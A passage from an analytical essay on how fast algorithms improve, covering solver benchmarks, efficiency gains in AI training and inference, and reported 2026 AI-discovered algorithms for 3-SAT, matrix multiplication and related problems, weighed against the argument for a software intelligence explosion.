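In mixed-integer programming, some of the amounts must be whole numbers, such as the number of factories to build. This makes the problem much harder. Solvers, the software for these problems, work through a long series of ordinary linear programs, so faster linear programming makes them faster too.

Bixby ran twelve versions of the CPLEX solver, released between 1991 and 2007, on identical machines with 1,892 real problems. The biggest speedup between versions, more than tenfold, came in 1998, after the developers had gone through some thirty years of published theory, almost none of which was in commercial software, and added as much of it as they could. The second biggest, nearly 5.5-fold, came when a method from 1954 matured. A sudden jump in performance can come from old ideas, and a discovery can take decades to have its effect. This counts against the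 premise that each round of improvement is quick, although AI programmers might shorten such delays a great deal.

Bixby multiplied the speedups from all the steps and got a total speedup of 29,000 times. But *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) mentions another comparison of the first and last of those versions, which found an average speedup of only 68 times.

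The 30,000-second time limit probably explains the difference. If the old version would have needed ten years to solve a problem, a direct comparison records only 30,000 seconds and misses most of the gain. Bixby compared each version with the next and left out problems that neither could solve, so harder problems, on which the gains tend to be larger, entered the comparison as the solvers improved. Both numbers are correct, but either one alone leaves out a lot.

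Koch and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own data, because they could get any speedup from 37 to more than 8,000 by changing the time limit and the penalty for unsolved problems. They preferred to report two results. On problems that both the 2001 and 2020 solvers could finish, better algorithms gave a speedup of about 50 for mixed-integer programming and 9 for linear programming, while hardware gave about 20. Of 240 newer mixed-integer problems, 149 could not be solved by any old solver, even with a full day on a modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those.

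The second result seems more important, because making an unsolvable problem solvable can change what people do. Koch and colleagues add that each new idea was helping a smaller share of problems, although solvers were still improving with every release.

SAT solvers have improved too, although no one has found a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran modern solvers on a computer from 1999 and old solvers on a computer from 2019. Each group had three solvers, and the table shows how many of 200 problems at least one of the three solved within 15 minutes.

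| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 87 | 124 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 124 | 198 |

On this measure, twenty years of better software helped exactly as much as twenty years of better hardware. The best single new solver solved 106 problems on the old machine, while the best old solver solved 93 on the new one. The exact tie is a coincidence, and a different set of problems could put either software or hardware ahead.

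### Grace's six domains

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) examined similar records for clues about an intelligence explosion. Grace reasoned that if algorithms reliably take between six months and five years to become twice as good, an intelligence explosion might take about that long, but cautioned that AI researchers more capable than people could be faster.

The domains were SAT solving, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (which includes mixed-integer programming) and machine learning:

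- In competitions between 2007 and 2011, SAT solvers took roughly 5–15% less time each year, with larger gains on problems that had initially taken longer.
- Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, with hardware probably responsible for about half of this. Go programs gained about one handicap stone a year.
- The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time spent on the records grew about 10,000-fold over two decades.
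- Some mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every year.
- Machine learning showed steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy in many areas. AI Impacts, a research group, warns that this summary does not cover developments since 2013.

Overall, Grace estimated that algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware, and found that progress over several years was mostly smooth. This finding and the large, rare steps in Sherry and Thompson's survey can both be true, because a chess program or a solver combines dozens of methods and its score is an average over many games or problems. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a trend that looks steady partly because it averages problems of very different difficulty.

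An AI system depends on many methods, so a thousandfold speedup in one of them could improve the system's overall performance only slightly.

### Why software has kept pace with hardware

*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) also reports similar speedups from software and hardware. It says that software made mixed-integer solvers 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, and that hardware made them 570,000 times faster over almost the same period. The similarity is odd because a few huge companies make chips in factories that cost billions, while small groups of people invent algorithms and copy one another's ideas.

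One possible explanation is that hardware drives both. There may always be plenty of ideas for better algorithms, but people can't test them, or the ideas don't help, until computers are fast enough. According to Bixby's history, for example, the IBM 360 computers that appeared before 1970 let programmers try methods that would have been unworkable on earlier machines. In the SAT experiment, the modern solver that did best on the 2019 computer solved 195 problems on that machine but only 77 on the 1999 computer, fewer than either of the other two new solvers.

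This explanation, if right, is a serious problem for a software intelligence explosion, because algorithmic progress would slow once researchers had used up the ideas that existing chips could support.

If the explanation is right, algorithms that can divide their work among many processors should now improve fastest, because individual processors have gained relatively little speed in recent years while computers have gained more processors. Linear programming fits this fairly well. Barrier methods are easy to split across processors and increasingly outperform the simplex algorithm on large problems, whereas attempts to split the simplex algorithm have had little success.

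Mixed-integer programming fits this pattern less well. From 2001 to 2020 its algorithms got about 22% faster a year, and hardware only about 16%. The tenfold speedup in 1998 isn't obviously due to hardware either, since Bixby blames the long delay before it largely on the dominance of older programs. Better hardware probably helps, but these cases don't show that algorithms would stop improving without it.

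The apparent match between algorithmic and hardware progress may also be partly a selection effect. People measured solvers and chess programs because those were famous for improving. In Sherry and Thompson's larger sample, algorithms improve at rates from almost nothing to more than 1,000% a year, and these rates don't generally match hardware's.

### What the survey leaves out

Sherry and Thompson's sample also has selection bias because it comes from textbooks. Textbooks cover problems that people care about, and these have probably had more attention than most. That could make progress look faster than it usually is, or slower if researchers found the best possible algorithms long ago.

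The survey also covers only exact algorithms for exactly defined problems, and measures them by their worst-case performance. It leaves out approximate methods, quantum algorithms and any gain from spreading work over many processors. It counts an improvement from one exponential running time to another as zero, because the computation usually remains impossible on large inputs. The twenty years of progress in SAT solving would count as zero under these rules.

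The survey also doesn't measure memory use, which can matter as much as the number of steps because processors often have to wait for data. Rome and colleagues examined memory use in more than 800 algorithms from 118 families. Nearly 80% of the families had never had an asymptotic improvement in memory use, in many cases because the first algorithm already needed very little. In 17% of the families, the fastest algorithm now needs more memory than a slower one. That share has been rising, so a new algorithm may save less time than its reduction in steps suggests.

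The survey's biggest omission for AI is neural network training. No network is exactly correct for a task such as answering questions, so training does not meet the survey's definition of a problem, and researchers have had to measure its efficiency separately.

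## Efficiency gains in building AI models

Researchers measure training efficiency by tracking how much computation it takes to train a network to a fixed level of performance. A method that needs half as many arithmetic operations as another is twice as efficient. In an early result of this kind, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reported that by 2019 it took 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, the best image-recognition network of 2012. Efficiency had improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

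Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next word or word fragment in text it has not seen. Loss falls predictably as developers use more computation, along a curve called a scaling law. Researchers can use the scaling law for an old method to work out how much more computation that method would have needed to match a new one.

### Estimates from published results

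Retraining old models is expensive, so most estimates rely on results that other people have published. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu did this for image recognition in 2022 and found that the computation needed for a fixed performance halved about every nine months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known scaling law:

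L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants.

They then assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as increasing N and D by a fixed percentage every year. Training takes about 6ND operations, so the savings in N and D multiply. For example, if the model size needed for a given loss halved every 24 months and the text needed halved every 12 months, the computation needed would halve every 8 months.

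"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is nearly a threefold efficiency gain every year, much faster than hardware improved. Even so, larger computing budgets improved language models more than better algorithms did over the period.

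The formula assumes a steady rate of progress, so it could not have shown anything else. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the exponents of the scaling law changed, and these fitted the data almost as well. So we can't tell from the published results whether progress was sudden or steady.

The formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that without this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a 2026 review for the research organisation Epoch AI.

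Ho nevertheless thinks that progress has been fast. His best guess is now that efficiency has improved about tenfold a year, counting all stages of training. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. At that rate, the newer model should be about a million times more efficient, which Ho finds hard to believe because the two designs are not very different.

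### Removing one invention at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of these gains by training small language models with and without particular inventions, a method called ablation. They compared the computation each version needed to reach the same loss. Their test model was a Transformer, the type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and almost all large language models now use.

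| Change to the model or its training | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer, not after it | 1.87 times |
| Using the AdamW training method, not plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Marking word positions with "rotary" encoding, not the 2017 method | 1.44 times |
| Using a newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17 times |
| Changing how the size of the training steps varies over time | Under 1.05 times |

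None of these inventions doubled efficiency. If their separate gains and the gain from switching to Transformers had multiplied together, efficiency would have risen by a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine would probably work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributed. An AI system that found ten separate twofold speedups might likewise end up with much less than a thousandfold gain.

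Three other sources of progress were hard to test at this size. Published estimates put the gain from better training data at about three times, from "mixture of experts" designs (which use only part of the network for each word) at two times, and from better ways of splitting text into fragments at 1.6 times. Even with these, the total gain is only about 76 times, whereas Ho and colleagues' rate implies roughly 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

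### A gain that grows with the training budget

The usual calculation assumes that an invention saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a large one, and this assumption may account for most of the missing gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption by training Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. An LSTM, a leading design for language before 2017, reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer lets each word draw directly on all the earlier ones.

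They estimated that no model could get below a loss of 1.9 on their text. Above that minimum, the remaining loss after C operations of training was about:

- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The exponent matters most here because it makes the Transformer's loss fall faster as C grows, which increases its advantage. An LSTM trained with 10¹⁸ operations has a remaining loss of 39.7 × 10^(−1.206), or about 2.47. For a Transformer to reach the same loss, C^0.093 must equal 86.2 ÷ 2.47, or about 34.9. This gives C ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁶, about 26 times less computation than the LSTM used.

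| Operations for the LSTM | Operations for an equally good Transformer | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 times |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 times |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 90 times |
| 10²² | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 340 times |

Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget nearly doubles the gain, although nobody has invented anything new between one row and the next.

The gains from improvements made to Transformers after 2017 depended very little on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of these improvements at once, the exponent changed only from 0.093 to 0.089. The one other scale-dependent gain they found came from correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI had recommended putting most of any extra computation into bigger models. For a computing budget 100 times larger, their formula gives a model about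 29 times bigger and 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by ten times each in this example. The gain from this correction increases with the computing budget.

For the training budgets of 2023, the estimated gains since 2012 are:

- 352 times from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers
- 3.7 times from correcting the balance between model size and text
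- 2.6 times from everything else they counted

These multiply to about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. Measured in doublings, the first two account for 88% of it.

The total is very uncertain because the LSTM experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ operations, and the budgets of 2023 were about 100,000 times larger. Varying the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860 times, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations. The central figure has also changed as the team revised the paper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites it as 6,930 times. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but not to rely on any particular figure for 2023.

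If the conclusion is right, measured "algorithmic progress" also depends on which model is used as the baseline. A company could train the same kind of modern Transformer every year, on a growing budget, and invent nothing. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would seem to rise by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary modern Transformer. Some of the smooth growth in the historical estimates may therefore reflect smooth growth in spending on chips.

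### Better data

Another explanation is that much of the progress came from better training data rather than better algorithms. Studies that compare models by date and computation usually attribute any remaining improvement to algorithms, even when it came from the choice of training text. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares two families of open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. Their designs and training set-ups are practically identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic text about mathematics, programming and other subjects that the standard tests cover.

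Millidge admitted to offering no detailed evidence and suggested getting some by training old and new designs on old and new data. Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each period from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the different combinations of recipe and text. The oldest collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest drew on far more of the web, from which a program picked the text most likely to improve a model.

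They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. With budgets of 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain, and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both gave a 15-fold gain, or about 1.57-fold a year. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold, so these gains too may partly overlap.

The experiment supports Millidge at this scale, but Patel and Han warn against dismissing the recipes. Large training runs tend to break down in ways that small ones don't, and much of the work on recipes went into preventing that. That work made bigger budgets usable, a benefit that a small experiment can't detect. Careful selection of text may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from both mediocre and good text.

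The measured gain from better data also depends on the choice of tests. A collection that included scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions did worse than the old Reddit-based one, probably because the ten tests hardly covered those subjects. A collection can therefore score better partly because it resembles the tests.

This explanation fits poorly with the idea of a single brilliant discovery, because better data come from a lot of filtering, testing and buying. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year in 2025. Gains from filtering should also run out eventually, since most of the collections Patel and Han tested were selections from the same archive of web pages.

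On the other hand, AI might be well suited to this kind of work. Patel and Han cite a comment by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could simply try many ways of choosing data and keep whatever works. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the harder problem that AI might need millions of examples of people doing every kind of job. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop it.

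### Current figures and why they differ

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This frequently cited figure measures training time, not the number of operations, and the two can differ. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up training by moving less data in and out of memory, without reducing the number of operations.

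The efficiency of inference, which means running a finished model, determines how many AI workers a company can run on the same chips. The evidence comes from the prices of open-weight models. Any company can download these models and sell access to them, so competition should keep prices fairly close to costs. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell 3.2-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Raw prices fell much faster, by 9 to 900 times a year depending on the test and the score. Part of that fall came from developers spending more on training to make models cheaper to run.

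| Source | Fixed target | Yearly gain (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Computation to train an image classifier | 2.5 times (1.4–8) |
| Ho and colleagues | Computation to train a language model, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times (1.8–6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, at the largest budgets | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | Computation to reach a score on ten easy tests, 2019–2025 | 1.6 times (1.5–1.65) |
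| Cunningham and colleagues | Time to train to GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | 2.5 times |
| Tadepalli | Computation to run a model at a fixed science score | 3.2 times (1.5–6.8) |
| Epoch AI | Computation for all stages of training (best guess) | 10 times (2–50) |

Most central estimates have efficiency improving by a factor of about 1.5 to 3 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes a similar agreement among three sources, whose figures imply that the computation needed halves every 6 to 8 months. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because one source measures training efficiency, another measures inference efficiency, which could easily improve at a different rate, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

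The higher estimates mostly come from comparing recent models on tests of ability. Companies now rarely publish how much computation they use, so these comparisons rest on a few uncertain data points. Epoch AI's review compares OpenAI's GPT-5 with xAI's Grok 4, which was released about a month earlier. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 used around a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to an absurd 244 million-fold gain in a year.

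Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, can also inflate the figures. DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of an earlier model, BERT, for about 3% of the training computation. But BERT had to be trained first, and most estimates leave out that computation. Distillation makes existing abilities available with less computation but does not by itself produce a more capable model.

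Other errors make some estimates too low. Most of the lower estimates cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and miss the large gains that later training has recently brought. Ho's review cites an estimate that teaching models to reason at length before answering improved their results on some tests as much as using about ten times the training computation would, though such models cost more to run.

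The disagreement matters because growth models use these rates to estimate the returns to research. A twofold annual gain compounds to 32-fold over five years, and a tenfold annual gain to 100,000-fold.

### What a clever idea is worth without more chips

A software intelligence explosion would have to happen on a fixed stock of chips. If efficiency gains grow with the size of training runs, some of the past progress would not be available.

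Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two simple formulas. In the usual one, an AI system's capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used in training. In the other, an extreme case, capability equals T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. Suppose T stays at 100. Improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000 in both formulas. Improving A to 1,000 raises capability to 100,000 in the first formula but leaves it at 10,000 in the second, because the training run is too small to make use of the better algorithm.

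The truth is probably somewhere in between. The historical gains were modest for someone with a small computing budget. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that with only 10¹⁶ operations, all the inventions they considered would together give about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

A large AI company would be in a much better position, even if it could get no more chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, with the budgets of 2017, switching from LSTMs to Transformers already cut the compute needed by a factor of about 77, or about six doublings of efficiency. The larger budgets of 2023 added only about two more. So a company with a large fixed budget could still gain a great deal from an idea as good as the Transformer, but only once. To repeat the gain, it would need another idea of that size, and Gundlach and colleagues identified only one between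 2012 and 2023.

Of the discoveries in AI so far, the Transformer is the closest to the kind that the fast-algorithm argument requires. It arrived suddenly and made training AI models much more efficient. It did not set off a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement at the time, which is unsurprising because the language models of 2017 could not do AI research.

Finding such ideas could also be hard with limited compute. The formulas for LSTMs and Transformers predict equal performance at around 10¹³ operations. If the formulas held for runs that small, anyone who compared the two designs in even smaller runs would have concluded that the LSTM was better.

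However, researchers can run experiments at several small sizes and extrapolate. Gundlach and colleagues did this. Their final experiments took three days on eight chips of a type released in 2017, and were enough to show that the Transformer's curve was steeper. An AI system could test thousands of ideas this way and reserve large training runs for the best ones.

Extrapolation has gone wrong before, though. OpenAI based its 2020 advice about model size on extrapolation from small models, and later researchers traced the error partly to how small those models were. Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Large tests will probably remain necessary, so the supply of chips for experiments may be a separate limit. Even when a reliable forecast identifies a good idea, a company still needs a large training run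 to benefit from it.

A better reply, which Cunningham and colleagues also give, is that researchers may have found so many ideas that favour large budgets because budgets were growing. They had little reason to look for ways to get more out of small training runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, human or AI researchers would look for different improvements, as university laboratories with little money already do to some extent.

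Two pieces of evidence support this. Ho observes that AI capabilities improved considerably in the year before his review, although training computation grew little, and he thinks better data are the most likely reason. The time needed to match GPT-2 has also fallen 700-fold, which shows that large gains are possible at a fixed and fairly modest level of performance. Neither piece of evidence shows how long such gains would last, and Ho expects them to be hard to find because otherwise people would probably have found them already.

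## Fast algorithms found by AI, and what they changed

In October and November 2026, AI systems found new algorithms for several of the oldest problems in computer science. These are the best candidates so far for the kind of sudden discovery that the fast-algorithm argument depends on. As far as anyone has reported, none has made AI faster, for reasons that differ by problem.

### 3-SAT in subexponential time

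In 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, a formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", each with at most three variables. A solution has to make every clause true. Trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a faster method from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps. With 100 variables, this cuts the work from about 10³⁰ steps to 8 × 10²⁰, but each extra variable still multiplies the work by about 1.618.

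In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It states that for some constant ε greater than zero, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. If ETH is true, researchers could keep reducing the factor by which each extra variable multiplies the running time, but they could never bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

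OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own a day later. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a formula, which is harder than finding out whether there are any. They take about

2^(c · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where c is a constant. As n grows, the fraction log log n / √(log n) tends to zero, so the exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n. ETH is therefore false.

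The fraction shrinks extremely slowly, though. If c were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the fraction would be 1 for a formula with 65,536 variables, so the algorithm would be no faster than trying everything. The fraction would fall to one half only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, a number with 78 digits.

Majdoddin (2026) explains this slowness in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network of tables joined by strings of bits, and the answer is a sum over all possible values of the strings. The algorithm replaces this sum with a combination of sums that take less computation, merges groups of tables, and then does the same to the merged network. Each extra level of this process divides the exponent by about 1.4 but squares the number of tables required, so halving the exponent takes two levels. If the process began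 with 10 tables, the first halving would need 10,000, the second 10¹⁶ and the third 10⁶⁴.

The real constants are much worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to work out when its algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The version that achieves the best bound tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. A simpler version in the main text of OpenAI's paper is an exhaustive search up to about 2^(10¹⁰) variables. No computer could store a formula of either size, so OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula that anyone will ever write down.

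Anthropic treats its result as purely asymptotic. According to Majdoddin, it says its bound beats trying every assignment only when the logarithm of the number of clauses is above 8,000, and both companies say their algorithms are not for actual use.

Majdoddin also tried to make Anthropic's algorithm more practical. For counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, the original version was faster than the best earlier algorithm only above about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses. Within three days of the publication of Anthropic's paper, Majdoddin, working with Claude models, had lowered this threshold to about 2⁴²⁰, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

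Better constants can't make these algorithms practical, so a practical algorithm would need a different idea. Majdoddin proved that no algorithm in a class containing Anthropic's can gain anything on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables. OpenAI's algorithm is outside that class, but even with improvements that Majdoddin thought plausible but had not proved, it would not help below about 2^370,000 variables.

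The refutation also changed theory less than a *WIRED* headline, "decades of computer science research 'irrelevant'", suggested. Hundreds of lower bounds for other problems assumed ETH, but *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of them survive almost intact under an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. This hypothesis implies that no algorithm can reduce the exponent for 3-SAT from n to n^0.99, or to n raised to any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with this.

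The travelling salesman problem for n points on a flat map is an example. Under ETH, finding the shortest route took at least about 2^√n steps, ignoring constants in the exponent. The older hypothesis still rules out algorithms that take 2^(n^c) steps for any c below one half, such as 0.49.

The algorithms had some theoretical consequences. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extended the same kind of saving to every computation by a nondeterministic machine, an imaginary computer that always guesses right. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. But *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026), which examines whether ordinary computers can now imitate quantum computers more easily, concludes that the practical situation has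 probably not changed much.

### Matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication matters more to AI companies than 3-SAT does, because neural networks spend most of their computing time on it. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n × n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes fewer. When each matrix is divided into four blocks, the schoolbook method needs eight multiplications of blocks, and Strassen's needs seven. The blocks can be multiplied the same way, so each doubling of n multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8. The total therefore grows like n^2.81, where 2.81 is the base-2 logarithm of 7.

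The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of the matrix size that the number of operations can approach. Researchers spent decades lowering its best known value, mostly by tiny steps in recent years. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (October 2026) improved it by 0.00001776. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) recounts how OpenAI lowered it from about 2.371 to below 2.258 in late September, and to exactly 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October.

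The table compares four methods on matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, on the assumption that all of them have the same constant factor.

| Method | Exponent | Steps | Saving over schoolbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 1 trillion | None |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 170 billion | 6 times |
| Best known in 2024 | 2.371 | 3 billion | 330 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion | 1,000 times |

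A thousandfold saving would transform the economics of AI, but the table also lists a 330-fold saving for the 2024 method, which nobody uses to train neural networks. OpenAI's discovery improves on that method by only a factor of three at this size, even before accounting for constant factors.

The constants are not equal. OpenAI's proof shows that methods with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 exist but doesn't construct any. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's release, notes that the proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size". On 30 October, Pass (2026) gave an explicit algorithm in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, but calls it "galactic" because its constants are enormous.

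The method starts with the problem of multiplying the same polynomial A by several others, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Pass multiplies A by differences such as P₁ − zP₂ and P₂ − zP₃, where z is the variable. Shifting the results suitably and adding them cancels the middle terms, leaving only the first and last products with a gap of zeros between them. Part of another product fits into that gap, so c multiplications produce c + 1 complete products and part of one more. The polynomials become slightly longer, which offsets some of the gain.

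Pass repeats this packing in many variables at once until it yields a recipe for multiplying blocks, like Strassen's but vastly larger. For a given c, the exponent can get as close as one likes to

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

The exponent is about 2.37 for c = 10, roughly what half a century of earlier work had achieved, and about 2.26 for c = 100. It approaches 2.25 as c goes to infinity, so a better exponent requires a bigger recipe.

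If Pass's algorithm had a constant factor C times larger than the schoolbook method's, it would be faster only when n^0.75 was greater than C. For C = 1,000, the two methods would be equally fast on matrices with 10,000 rows. For C equal to a billion, the matrices would need a trillion rows. Maier concludes that practical computing will not change.

### Fourier transforms, spanning trees and linear programming

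A Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Since the 1960s the standard method has taken about N log N steps for N measurements. OpenAI got the power of log N slightly below 1 in early October 2026 and, as Aaronson reports, down to one half on 24 November. The November result is N(log N)^(1/2+o(1)) linear gates, where o(1) tends to zero as N grows. A linear gate multiplies two numbers by constants and adds the results.

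For a billion measurements, log N is about 30 and its square root is about 5.5. Ignoring the o(1) and the constants, the new method could save at most a factor of 5.5. Lipton's colleague Stan liked to say that log n is bounded, meaning that it stays small for any practical n.

An even smaller gain came from an algorithm for minimum spanning trees. The problem is to connect all the points of a network with the smallest total length of links, for instance to join a set of towns with the least cable. Aaronson describes a new method by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who say that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas. The method takes linear time and uses no randomness, which settles a question that had been open for decades. A randomised algorithm had already reached linear time, while the best previous method without randomness took n · α(n) steps, where α(n) grows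 so slowly that it is no more than 4 for any network that could exist.

OpenAI's linear programming result is harder to express as a speedup. Khachiyan's 1979 method runs in polynomial time, but Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic operations it performs can grow with the number of digits in the data. Replacing a price of 3 with 3.14159265 could require more operations, even though the number of variables and limits stays the same. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and limits. Nobody knew whether such an algorithm existed for linear programming until OpenAI found one.

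This is a major theoretical result, but commercial solvers usually store numbers to about 16 digits, so very long numbers rarely slow them down. Karmarkar's method led to several useful algorithms, and it is too early to rule out that the new one will lead to one too. But Khachiyan's method shows that a theoretical guarantee is only weak evidence of practical speed.

### Lower bounds as ceilings

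The releases of 24 November also included OpenAI's proof that no method can multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4, which limits what later discoveries can achieve. Maier gives a version for matrices of any given size, showing that multiplying two n × n matrices by arithmetic takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted.

For n = 10,000, this lower bound is 500 million multiplications. The schoolbook method uses a trillion, so no algorithm can reduce the number by more than a factor of 2,000. An AI system that halved the number in every round of self-improvement would have to stop after ten rounds, however intelligent it had become.

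The ceiling at this size is not very new. Markus Bläser had already proved a lower bound of about 2.5n² multiplications, which is 250 million for n = 10,000. Any method also has to write down the n² entries of the answer, so none can save more than a factor of 10,000. The new proof matters mainly to theorists, because it shows how the ceiling changes as n grows. Many theorists had expected the exponent to be 2.

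The proof is by contradiction. Certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different have a proven minimum size. If some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it repeatedly to shrink these networks below that minimum, so no such algorithm can exist.

A month earlier, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) had shown in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that no combination of the ingredients in OpenAI's October proof could give an exponent below 9/4. An entirely different method might still have achieved one, but the November proof rules this out for all methods that get exact answers by arithmetic.

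Some problems now leave almost no room for faster algorithms. Under the bounds that Amanov and colleagues give, multiplying an n² × n matrix by an n × n² matrix takes only slightly more than n⁴ steps, which is close to the minimum because the answer has n⁴ entries. The Fourier transform also has a matching lower bound. Further improvements to these methods would have to come from reducing the constants and the o(1) terms.

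These discoveries came in a series, as expected from the fast-algorithm argument. A better bound for matrix multiplication followed OpenAI's first within days, and a proof that the exponent can't go any lower followed within two months. The power of log N for Fourier transforms went from just under 1 to its final value in seven weeks. But each series ended at a limit, which more capable AI reached sooner but did not change. These limits are a problem for the premise that gains do not shrink, at least for anyone who expects the gains to keep coming from the same few computations.

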